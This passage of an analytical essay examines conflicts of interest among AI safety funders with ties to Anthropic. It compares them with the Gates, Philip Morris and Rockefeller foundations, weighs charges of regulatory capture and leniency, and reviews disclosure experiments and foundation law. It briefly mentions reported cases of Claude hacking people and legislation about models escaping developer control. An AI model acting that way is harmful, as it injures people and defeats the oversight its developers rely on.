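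The reporters compared the foundation's holdings with lists from services that rate companies' behaviour. They concluded that at least $8.7 billion, or 41% of its assets outside government bonds, was in companies that ran counter to its charitable goals or social philosophy. This number sounds worse than it is, because an equal investment in each of the 100 largest American companies would have put 48% in companies that Calvert, one of the services, disapproved of.

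The oil shares also aren't much of a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense. Holding them may be hypocritical, but it is hard to see how they would distort a decision about measles vaccine. The drug shares are more of a conflict, because a campaign for cheap generic drugs would have helped the patients the foundation served but reduced the value of its investments. In 2005 it had nearly $1.5 billion in companies that critics accused of keeping medicines out of poor people's reach, while it was spending heavily on AIDS.

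Critics told the newspaper that the foundation's caution about patents might come from Bill Gates's position at Microsoft, which relied on the same kind of legal protection. The foundation answered that private industry needs adequate incentives to develop new drugs. Gates may have sincerely believed this because of his experience at Microsoft, in which case selling the drug shares would not have changed his view.

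The Gates Foundation said it would review its investments, then reversed itself a day later, according to PR Watch's *Gates Foundation Retreats From Responsibility*. Its chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, called it "naive" to think that an individual shareholder could change what companies do, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Chief Executive of Gates Foundation Clarifies Its Stance on Social Investing* (2007). The foundation argued in *Our Investments* (2007) that ranking companies was outside its expertise and would take effort away from its grants. It made two exceptions, ruling out tobacco shares and shares that created a conflict of interest for Bill or Melinda Gates, but did not list conflicts for the foundation itself.

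The Gates Foundation's main protection was the separation of its grants from its investments. A separate trust now holds the endowment, and the foundation says that its board and staff have no influence over the trust's investments and see only public information about them, "with the exception of Bill". That exception is significant because Gates is the trustee of the endowment and also sits on the foundation's board. The tax return also lists the holdings, so grant officers can look them up.

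In 2011, Stuckler and colleagues made a more systematic study of the Gates, Ford, Kellogg, Robert Wood Johnson and Rockefeller foundations, with most of the detail on Gates. They asked where each foundation's money came from, who decided how to spend it and who benefited. They traced shareholdings through tax returns and stock market filings, then compared the foundations' leaders with the board members of food and drug companies.

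The Gates Foundation had several ties to Coca-Cola. It owned more than 15 million Coca-Cola shares, which made up over 7% of its stock portfolio. About half of the portfolio was in Berkshire Hathaway, whose biggest investment was Coca-Cola. Berkshire's head, Warren Buffett, was a trustee of the foundation and had been a Coca-Cola director until 2006. The foundation had also given $7.5 million to a project that helped African fruit farmers become Coca-Cola suppliers. Less than 3% of its global health money went to chronic diseases such as diabetes, to which sugary drinks contribute.

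The foundation's conflict policy exempted employees from disclosing shares in Berkshire or Microsoft. The exemption was presumably meant to save paperwork, but it covered the two companies closest to the foundation's main donors.

Stuckler and colleagues said they could not tell whether any of these links had led to a particular decision. A juice project of that size would barely affect Coca-Cola's share price, and a founder whose main interest is vaccines will neglect diabetes whatever stocks he owns. If the links mattered, it is more likely because of familiarity than profit, since people who know a company well and admire it will think of it when they need a partner.

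The trust sold nearly $2.7 billion of McDonald's, Coca-Cola and Exxon shares in the last three months of 2014, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Divests From McDonald's, Coca-Cola, Exxon* (2015). By 2016 it had cut its known fossil fuel holdings by 85%, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Further Cuts Fuel Holdings, Selling BP Stake* (2016) reported. The trust gave no reasons, so outsiders don't know whether the critics had persuaded it or its managers expected better returns elsewhere.

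### A foundation that a tobacco company paid for

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, announced in September 2017 that it would give about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation aimed to end smoking within a generation. It owned no tobacco shares, but Philip Morris supplied its whole budget. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control when he worked there.

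The foundation announced this tie on its first day, along with rules meant to keep the company out of its decisions. The World Health Organization still refused to work with it and told governments to refuse too, citing the treaty, which obliges governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. Seventeen public health schools in the United States and Canada soon said they would not take the foundation's money.

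Like Thompson, the World Health Organization judged the situation rather than motives, so its refusal did not depend on finding that the foundation had done anything wrong. The foundation wanted to help smokers switch to less harmful products, which Philip Morris sells. Some researchers with no industry money also favour switching, so the foundation's support for it doesn't by itself show that the company was steering the foundation. But the boycott meant that even the foundation's good work would have trouble finding an audience. Philip Morris ended its funding in 2023 with a last large payment, and the foundation changed its name the following year.

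### The Rockefeller Brothers Fund leaves oil

The grandsons of John D. Rockefeller, who founded Standard Oil, set up the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in 1940. By 2014 the fund had about $860 million and was well known for funding work on climate change, but it still had a small part of its endowment in fossil fuels. That September it announced it would sell those investments, beginning with coal and tar sands. The fund had disclosed the contradiction itself, and nobody has shown that the holdings weakened its climate grants.

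The Rockefeller family had had little success influencing ExxonMobil, Standard Oil's largest descendant, as shareholders. In 2008 some family members backed a proposal to give the company an independent chair, but the other shareholders voted it down. Selling its shares did not make the fund look neutral to Exxon either. After Rockefeller charities paid for journalism about what Exxon had known of climate change, the company accused them of conspiring against it.

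### Which precedent fits which tie

| Tie in AI safety | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, with nearly the same directors on both boards | Robert Wood Johnson Foundation around 1970 | The 1969 limits on shareholdings do not bind it, because it is a public charity |
| The Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away, if Good Ventures has them | Robert Wood Johnson Foundation in 1997 | Under 1% of the company, and no group of its former executives on the board |
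| Anthropic's founders, if they pay for AI safety work | Rockefeller Foundation in 1914 | They have promised to give away most of their wealth, and to many causes |
| Anthropic paying for its own evaluation | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | No treaty tells anyone to refuse the money |
| Coefficient's plan to pass AI shares to a malaria charity | Rockefeller Brothers Fund in 2014 | Coefficient expects to make new AI investments |
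| Early Anthropic shares bought by Tallinn and Macroscopic | None of the five | The buyers chose the company in order to make AI safer |

The OpenAI Foundation is the closest match to any of the older cases. Its stake in OpenAI is a little larger than the one Johnson left, and its directors also have duties to the company. Johnson's trustees came to feel responsible for his company's welfare even though the charity's purpose was health. The OpenAI Foundation's directors have a better reason to feel that way, since the foundation is supposed to oversee the business, but that makes the feeling harder to notice and resist.

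The foundations' conduct seems to have suffered most where the same people ran, or had recently run, both the company and the charity. This was true of Rockefeller in 1914 and of the Johnson foundation for decades. Gates's tie was mostly through its investments, and two thorough investigations could not show that any grant had been distorted. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and investigators saw far more private papers in the first two. Still, the pattern is a reason to worry more about company founders and directors who make grants than about shares held in an endowment. Karnofsky was somewhere in between while he led Open Philanthropy, because he was married to Anthropic's president but could not run the company.

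The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's deal with Vertex is a better guide to Tallinn's investment than any of these five. The Rockefeller brothers' heirs could sell their oil holdings without having to explain why they had bought them, and selling implied criticism of their grandfather's generation at most. An AI donor who sells a stake bought for the sake of safety has to consider whether buying it was a mistake.

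The tobacco comparison will appeal most to critics of the AI companies, but it is the weakest. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and the manufacturers spent decades denying it. Anthropic's products are useful to many people, and its leaders often talk about the dangers of AI. By 2017 nobody at the World Health Organization needed to ask whether Philip Morris might be a good influence on smoking, but people who are frightened of AI still disagree about whether Anthropic makes things better or worse. A general boycott of its money would therefore be much harder to justify. METR's refusal of company money resembles the public health schools' refusal, and it doesn't depend on settling that disagreement.

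The age of the companies also matters. Johnson & Johnson was 50 years old when its founder's son started the charity, and Standard Oil was older than anyone running the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in 2014. Those foundations had little influence over whether their industries existed. The AI donors made their main decisions when the companies were new, which gave them more influence and more responsibility.

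AI safety also has fewer organizations that could check a funder with a conflict of interest. Governments, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association worked alongside the Johnson foundation in its anti-smoking campaign, and the Russell Sage Foundation could examine Rockefeller's scheme at the Colorado mines without asking him for money. A researcher who wanted to examine Coefficient's grants in the same way would have trouble finding a sponsor that was both large enough and unconnected.

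The older cases also took a long time to become public. The Chronicle's account of the pain grant appeared 25 years after the foundation made the grant, and the same delay would put a full account of the 2021 Anthropic investments in 2046. Lawsuits can bring information out sooner, as Musk's case against OpenAI did with the email, which Open Philanthropy had never published, about Karnofsky's objections to a for-profit OpenAI.

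## Does the money serve Anthropic? Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse the AI safety funders of two nearly opposite things. Some, mostly outside the field, allege regulatory capture. They believe the funders pay for alarm about AI and for regulation that would protect Anthropic from its rivals. Others, mostly inside the field, believe the funders' ties have made them and their grantees too lenient with Anthropic.

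The two charges can't both be wholly true, because the capture charge implies that grantees push for more regulation than impartial groups would, while the leniency charge implies that they push for less. Both could be partly true if grantees speak out about AI in general, say little about Anthropic, and support whatever rules Anthropic finds comfortable. The best test is how grantees act when Anthropic wants weaker rules than they want, as it did in October 2026.

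### How the capture charge developed

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article was part of a series by Brendan Bordelon, according to *Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles*. According to the summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. This was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits cover such salaries.

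Unlike later critics, those in Politico's story feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would constrain technology companies. On that view, Open Philanthropy's money helped the companies by keeping regulation away. A week later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that some of the new groups funded by donors such as Moskovitz wanted limits on developing advanced models. Such limits would have affected OpenAI and Anthropic before almost anyone else, so the fear of distraction does not apply well to those groups.

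By 2025 the usual complaint was that safety money produced too much regulation. That October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought harmed start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from California's law.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was using Musk's lawsuit to ask who paid its critics. In August 2025 it served a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, on Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. A sheriff's deputy brought another subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) that Encode had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and filed a brief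 supporting some of Musk's arguments. Encode was also campaigning for SB 53, a California AI transparency bill then before the legislature.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests, which Mowshowitz transcribed in *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI wanted the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates, and every document about SB 53. Several requests concerned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg, and two named the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded. None of the nine named Anthropic. OpenAI sent a similar demand to the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him.

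OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The question was fair, because a group that campaigns against one AI company should be willing to say whether its donors own part of another, and several large safety donors have owned part of Anthropic. But OpenAI didn't need a campaigner's private messages about a pending bill to find out. It also had a far-fetched suspicion that one group was linked to Musk, because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company that an elderly couple had named Tesla Place after their street.

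Encode said Musk did not fund it, and it refused to hand over any documents. Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, so the subpoenas did little to settle who funds the critics.

Bass made the broadest version of the charge in September 2026, when he called for a congressional investigation of what he named the "Anthropic Network". He argued that Anthropic's rising share price gives safety groups more money, which they spend on alarming journalism and on evaluators such as METR. In his account, the alarm helps Anthropic by making its models sound more powerful and increasing demand for regulation. He thought none of the participants could risk stopping, because many of the groups would fail if Anthropic failed.

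### The capture charge, premise by premise

Put together, these accusations amount to an argument with five premises:

1. People who invested in Anthropic pay for groups that warn about AI and campaign for regulation.
2. Those groups and Anthropic belong to the same social circle.
3. The rules that the groups want would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.
4. The funders support the groups partly for that reason.
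5. The groups depend so heavily on Anthropic's success that they will not act against its interests.

The first premise is well documented, and so is the second for many of the people involved. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, adds that Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell in 2010 about where to give $10,000. The website for his sister's wedding to Holden Karnofsky described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism". The connection therefore predates Anthropic, so the friendships are unlikely to have been a business strategy.

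The third premise is an inference about costs. Regulation can protect a large company because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If a law costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. But the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up would be exempt from them, and OpenAI and Google can afford them as easily as Anthropic can. A law of this kind protects Anthropic only from companies above the threshold whose revenue is still low enough for the cost to matter. For a company just over the threshold, $20 million would be 4% of revenue.

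A licensing law could do much more to keep competitors out, because a regulator can delay or deny a newcomer's license. Blumenthal was working on such a law in 2023, so critics had a better case then than they have now against SB 53.

No public document supports the fourth premise. Moskovitz gave away his Anthropic shares and then publicly called for Anthropic to slow down, which would be odd if he were spending money to protect the company's position. A defender of the capture charge could answer that Moskovitz still wants the nonprofit that holds the shares to prosper. That is possible, but there are far cheaper ways to help a nonprofit than paying for campaigns that might wreck its main investment.

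The people making the charge have interests of their own. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers. The Decoder reported that a political fund backed by technology investors and AI firms had raised more than $100 million to fight AI regulation. Lazzaro noted that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The critics may still be right about the safety funders, but others have also paid to influence AI policy.

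### The leniency charge

Ben Hoffman made an early version of the leniency charge in 2017, before Anthropic existed, about grantees' silence on OpenAI. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, later made a related complaint about Open Philanthropy and the groups around it. According to a commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, she thought many effective altruist institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause because they might lose influence.

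Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, described how a donor can restrict grants without issuing orders. He said on a podcast that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that projects then had to pose an *obviously* low risk to it (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*). By his account, Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions, so they avoided anything doubtful. Open Philanthropy declined to join the podcast but sent a written response. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided".

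Habryka's complaint was about reputation, and he was not accusing anyone of protecting Anthropic. But the process he describes could protect it even if the donor doesn't care about money. If staff have to guess what Moskovitz would dislike, they have an obvious reason to avoid a campaign against a company he had backed. Concern for reputation could also have the opposite effect, since a funder that seems lenient toward Anthropic will attract criticism too.

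The evidence for the leniency charge is uneven:

1. *The main funders have had money, friends or family at Anthropic.* This is documented.
2. *Anthropic's critics have few other places to apply.* This is documented for 2025, when investors in Anthropic's first round were behind most of the field's giving. It should be less true in 2026.
3. *Grantees and grant officers guess what the donor dislikes and avoid it.* Habryka gives some testimony for this, but about reputation and not about Anthropic.
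4. *Funders reject proposals that would trouble Anthropic, or discourage people from writing them.* This is an inference, with no known example.
5. *Published criticism of Anthropic is therefore milder than it would otherwise be.* The events of late 2026 contradict this if it means that the field spares Anthropic. It could still be true of earlier years, or of particular kinds of criticism.

Carlsmith showed his post about leaving Open Philanthropy to communications staff there and at Anthropic before he published it. This is normal for someone changing jobs, and the post contains a good deal of criticism. But it is a small example of how a writer with ties to both organisations has to consider how each will read a piece before publishing it.

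### What the groups did when Anthropic disagreed

Three bills give some evidence about whether safety groups follow Anthropic's wishes.

| Bill | Safety groups | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | Helped to sponsor it | Asked for changes, then cautiously favoured the amended bill |
| California's SB 53, which became law in 2025 | Campaigned for it | Supported it |
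| Anthropic's draft federal bill, leaked in October 2026 | Several prominent groups attacked it | Wrote it |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Its sponsors included Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded. Anthropic objected to parts of the original bill, including the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that it wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill.

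This does not fit the capture charge well. If the groups had been working for Anthropic, it would presumably have liked their bill from the start, but Anthropic helped to weaken the bill. The episode also does not suggest that the groups waited for Anthropic's permission. They did have good reason to accept its changes, because an endorsement from a frontier company could have helped to persuade the governor.

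The groups and Anthropic agreed on SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI wanted California to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. Kwon said OpenAI had never opposed the bill and only wanted it to match other standards. Amodei has said Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one that passed.

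SB 53 is consistent with either charge. The groups could have been serving Anthropic, or Anthropic could have been supporting a law mild enough to suit it. Anthropic and the groups could also have agreed on the merits. Learning more requires a case in which the two wanted different things.

### The leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October 2026. Anthropic had been showing it to congressional offices, although Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already introduced a bipartisan AI safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

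Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the company they were checking could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

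Hashim (2026) compared the two bills in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, published in Transformer. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. But Anthropic's draft had no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Under the draft, the court would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

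Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law replacing state rules should at least set up a federal system that could change over time, but the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards. Hashim did credit Anthropic with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

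The reaction is evidence against both accusations. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published Hashim's attack on the bill three days after the leak and a month before Anthropic's listing. If Coefficient's grantees had to serve Anthropic or spare it embarrassment, Transformer would probably have treated the bill favorably or ignored it.

The draft also fits poorly with the accusation of regulatory capture. A company that wanted to use the government against its rivals would want officials to have strong powers over them, but Anthropic's draft made it hard to block anyone's model. It would have suited OpenAI and Google too, because all three companies would have escaped some state rules. Anthropic may have been protecting its own business, as Hashim thought, but it did so by asking for less regulation than the supposed members of its network wanted.

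Part of the network theory still holds. The groups' preference for licensed evaluators could benefit established evaluators such as METR, which would get a licence more easily than a new competitor. That would be a reason to discount an evaluator's opinion on licensing, but it would not make the evaluator an agent of Anthropic, which had left licensing out.

### How much the bills should change someone's mind

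Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that prominent safety groups put Anthropic's interests first. Groups that did so would perhaps have had a 90% chance of supporting SB 53, and groups that didn't, an 80% chance. The groups' support for the bill should then raise that person's estimate only to 53%.

Now suppose the groups had a 20% chance of publicly attacking Anthropic's draft if they put Anthropic first, and an 80% chance if they did not. After the attack, the suspicion that they put Anthropic first should fall from 53% to about 22%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases would remain under most reasonable changes to them. Critics who point to shared support for popular safety laws are using some of the weakest evidence available.

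The calculation also assumes that the groups depend on the funders. Transformer's funding is public, but Kwon complained that Encode had not fully disclosed its own. If Encode gets little money from the funders, Calvin's anger is a weaker test of their influence.

### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said that Anthropic had put its existing policy ideas into legal language because congressional offices had asked for this, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had long held that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the wording so that states kept an important role, including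 in standards for evaluators.

Cimino said that a court should be able to block a model quickly, but that such a large power needed protection against abuse. He compared this to workplace safety law. Mowshowitz answered that even under that law, officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that some AI disasters could become irreversible while lawyers argued. Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable, especially for a company that has clashed with the government. But Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, because an emergency process has to be quick.

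Calvin then listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, including the bill, the weakened Responsible Scaling Policy, and a letter telling Congress that cases of Claude hacking people were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply. Amodei thanked Calvin, agreed that Anthropic could have handled several of these matters better, and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility.

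His main answer was that Anthropic had done more for safety, at real commercial cost, than Calvin's list suggested. His examples included supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the Mythos model and supporting chip export controls. He called the strategy a "race to the top", in which a frontier company shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone.

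Most of these examples count against the idea that Anthropic treats safety only as a way to make money. Export controls are weaker evidence, because they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were costly, but thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

### The break in late 2026

The quarrel went well beyond one bill. Nolan reported that Anthropic had counted AI safety researchers and policy experts among its closest allies for most of its history, but that some prominent ones now saw it as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman considers too entangled with the industry and its donors.

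On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful ones without human direction. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

Bass had presented Coxon as a product of the Anthropic Network. It is hard to see how Anthropic benefits when a former employee calls for a ban on work it may depend on. Bass could say that even this makes Anthropic's models sound impressive. But if praise and protest both count as publicity, nothing Anthropic's critics do could be evidence against Bass's theory.

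An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted AI companies to compete on safety and that it remained true to its vision. At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." Neither statement was about the funders. Moskovitz and Karnofsky have answered for themselves, mostly by explaining their motives.

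The break is good evidence that a person can attack Anthropic in the strongest terms and remain prominent in AI safety. It is much weaker evidence about how funders treat their grantees, because Coxon came from Anthropic's own staff. It is unclear who paid for the protest, or whether it cost much.

### Criticism that nobody wrote

Public criticism is a poor measure of how much criticism the ties have prevented. Suppose 30 people in the field would attack Anthropic openly if they never had to think about money, but 12 of them stay quiet for fear of losing a grant. A reporter can still find the other 18, more than enough for an article about a rift. The article would be accurate, and the leniency charge would also be largely right.

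Cost matters too. A lawyer with a salary can read a leaked bill and condemn it over a weekend, but a two-year investigation of Anthropic's internal safety record needs researchers, legal advice and a donor to pay for them. The response to the bill shows that some people with jobs in the field feel free to speak, but it can't show that a funder would pay for the investigation. If researchers don't expect to get the money, they won't write a proposal, and there will be no rejection for a journalist to find.

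Comparing how the same groups treat different companies would help a little in judging whether funders' ties protect Anthropic. If they do, the funders' grantees should be harder on OpenAI for similar conduct. Encode and the Midas Project campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. But OpenAI was changing how a charity's assets were controlled, and Anthropic had never been a charity, so an impartial group could also have had good reason to focus on OpenAI.

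The evidence is also mostly recent. By October 2026 Anthropic was one of the most valuable companies in the world, its founders no longer needed their old friends' money, and Moskovitz had given his shares away. Criticism would have had more effect between 2021 and 2024, when Anthropic was still hiring its first few hundred people, many of them from the AI safety community. In those years Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Moskovitz combined their roles at Open Philanthropy with close ties to Anthropic, and any critics who were discouraged would have left the least evidence of it.

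## What disclosure, recusal and giving up the stake can fix

Nobody can recover the criticism of Anthropic that people may have held back between 2021 and 2024, so it makes more sense to deal with a tie before it affects a decision. A funder can disclose the tie, recuse the conflicted person, or give up the interest that creates the conflict. Each remedy works for some ties but does almost nothing for others.

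### Disclosure at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy used to publish notes about personal relationships alongside its grants, such as the 2017 note about Karnofsky's engagement and his housemates at OpenAI. In August 2017 it stopped doing this by default, and it removed most of the old notes from its website. Staff who investigated grants still had to declare relationships internally, and whoever approved a grant had to consider them.

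Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explained that the organisation's views on what was important to share had changed, and that some notes seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. The organisation kept a few notes that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant. The change came in the same month as Karnofsky's wedding to Daniela Amodei, probably by coincidence, since the note that named them both stayed online.

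Privacy is a good reason to protect a junior officer who once dated someone at a small charity, but a poor reason to keep quiet about a relationship between the head of the largest funder and a senior figure at a company. One critic pointed out that under the newer policy, Open Philanthropy could make another grant like the one to OpenAI without telling the public about the relationships. Another forum user thought it unfair to discuss people's relationships without their consent.

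A funder could mostly satisfy both of them by publishing the kind of tie and the remedy but not the person's name. For example, it could write on a grant page that the first investigator was married to an employee of the grantee and that a colleague had taken over. In such a small field, some readers would guess who it was, but they would also learn that the funder had dealt with the problem.

### The current policy, tested on old cases

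*Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* observed that the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations published their conflict policies, while outsiders could see Open Philanthropy's relationship policy but not its full rules. Open Philanthropy later published a summary. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, would have treated the best-known ties very unevenly.

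Coefficient now discourages its staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead. This advice would have applied to Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI, which was a nonprofit and a grantee in 2017. It would not have covered Muehlhauser's seat at Anthropic because Anthropic is a business, though he would have had to report the conflict to the legal team.

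Coefficient bans its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, but the public summary does not name the companies. The ban appears to cover trading but not ownership, so if Anthropic were on the list, an officer who already had Anthropic shares could keep them but not sell them. Officers must also declare financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and update the declaration at least once a year.

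The largest gap concerns the donors. The policy applies to "team members", and the summary does not mention Moskovitz, Tuna or directors in general. By contrast, Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies' *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers directors, committee members and board-appointed advisers as well as employees. The version Open Philanthropy had online in 2025 included the example of a staff member whose spouse was an executive at a grantee, but Coefficient's summary has dropped it.

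The summary also doesn't mention Anthropic. Coefficient has since announced that it gives away AI shares by default, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith in September 2026 that "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He added that he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others involved. That is a surprising description of an organisation whose main donor helped to start Anthropic and whose co-founder is married to Anthropic's president, though it may be true of Berger himself.

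A one-page disclosure would be more useful than the denial. It could cover whether any entity that funds Coefficient's grants holds Anthropic shares, roughly what fraction of that entity's assets those shares make up, and which directors have relatives working at Anthropic or money invested in it.

### Experiments on disclosure

A disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in jars seen only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser got advice from someone who had looked at the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high.

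Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $20.16 when the guessers did not know about the conflict, and $24.16 when they did. Guessers who knew about the conflict guessed $6.02 below the advice on average, compared with $3.35 below it for those who didn't. The extra discount of $2.67 didn't make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration, so guessers who knew about the conflict earned less than those who didn't.

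The researchers thought that advisers exaggerated partly to offset how much they expected people to discount their advice, and partly because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Either could happen at a funder. An officer who has declared a friendship with someone at Anthropic may feel they have done their duty and worry less about whether the friendship is affecting the grant.

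Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict turned it down more often, and so gave better advice. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure reduced bias in a medical setting but increased it in a financial one, perhaps because people expect doctors to put patients first. Grant officers at safety funders may be more like the doctors, but nobody seems to have tested them.

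*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people were sometimes more likely to follow advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, even though they trusted the advice less, because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure was weaker if they could decide in private or heard about the conflict from somebody else. An applicant who hears about a tie from the officer assessing the application is in an awkward position, which is a reason to put disclosures on a public page.

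These results suggest that disclosure is most valuable when the funder can still avoid the tie. A rule requiring funders to list every new holding in an AI company on their website might deter a donor from buying one, but it won't stop people from marrying. Readers also can't do much with a disclosure unless it gives them some idea of the tie's size. Guessers in the experiment discounted too little for a tie worth a few dollars, and Karnofsky's readers did not even know the size of his family's stake.

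### What US foundation law covers

Congress wrote the main rules for private foundations in 1969, partly because some families had used foundations to keep control of their businesses. The rule against self-dealing bans most sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its "disqualified persons". These include its main donors, its managers, their close relatives, and companies in which these people together hold more than 35% of the votes. The ban applies even if the price is fair. Moskovitz could therefore give Anthropic shares to Good Ventures but could not sell them to it, even at half price.

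The rule has little effect on grants that affect a company in which the donor has a small stake. Anthropic is not a disqualified person for Good Ventures merely because Moskovitz owned under 1% of it. If Good Ventures paid for a policy paper that happened to raise Anthropic's share price, the law would normally treat his gain as incidental and allow it.

Under the rule on excess business holdings, a foundation and its disqualified persons may together hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. The foundation must dispose of anything above the limit, usually within five years if the shares were a gift. But a foundation that owns no more than 2% of the voting stock and 2% of the total value is exempt, whatever its donors own.

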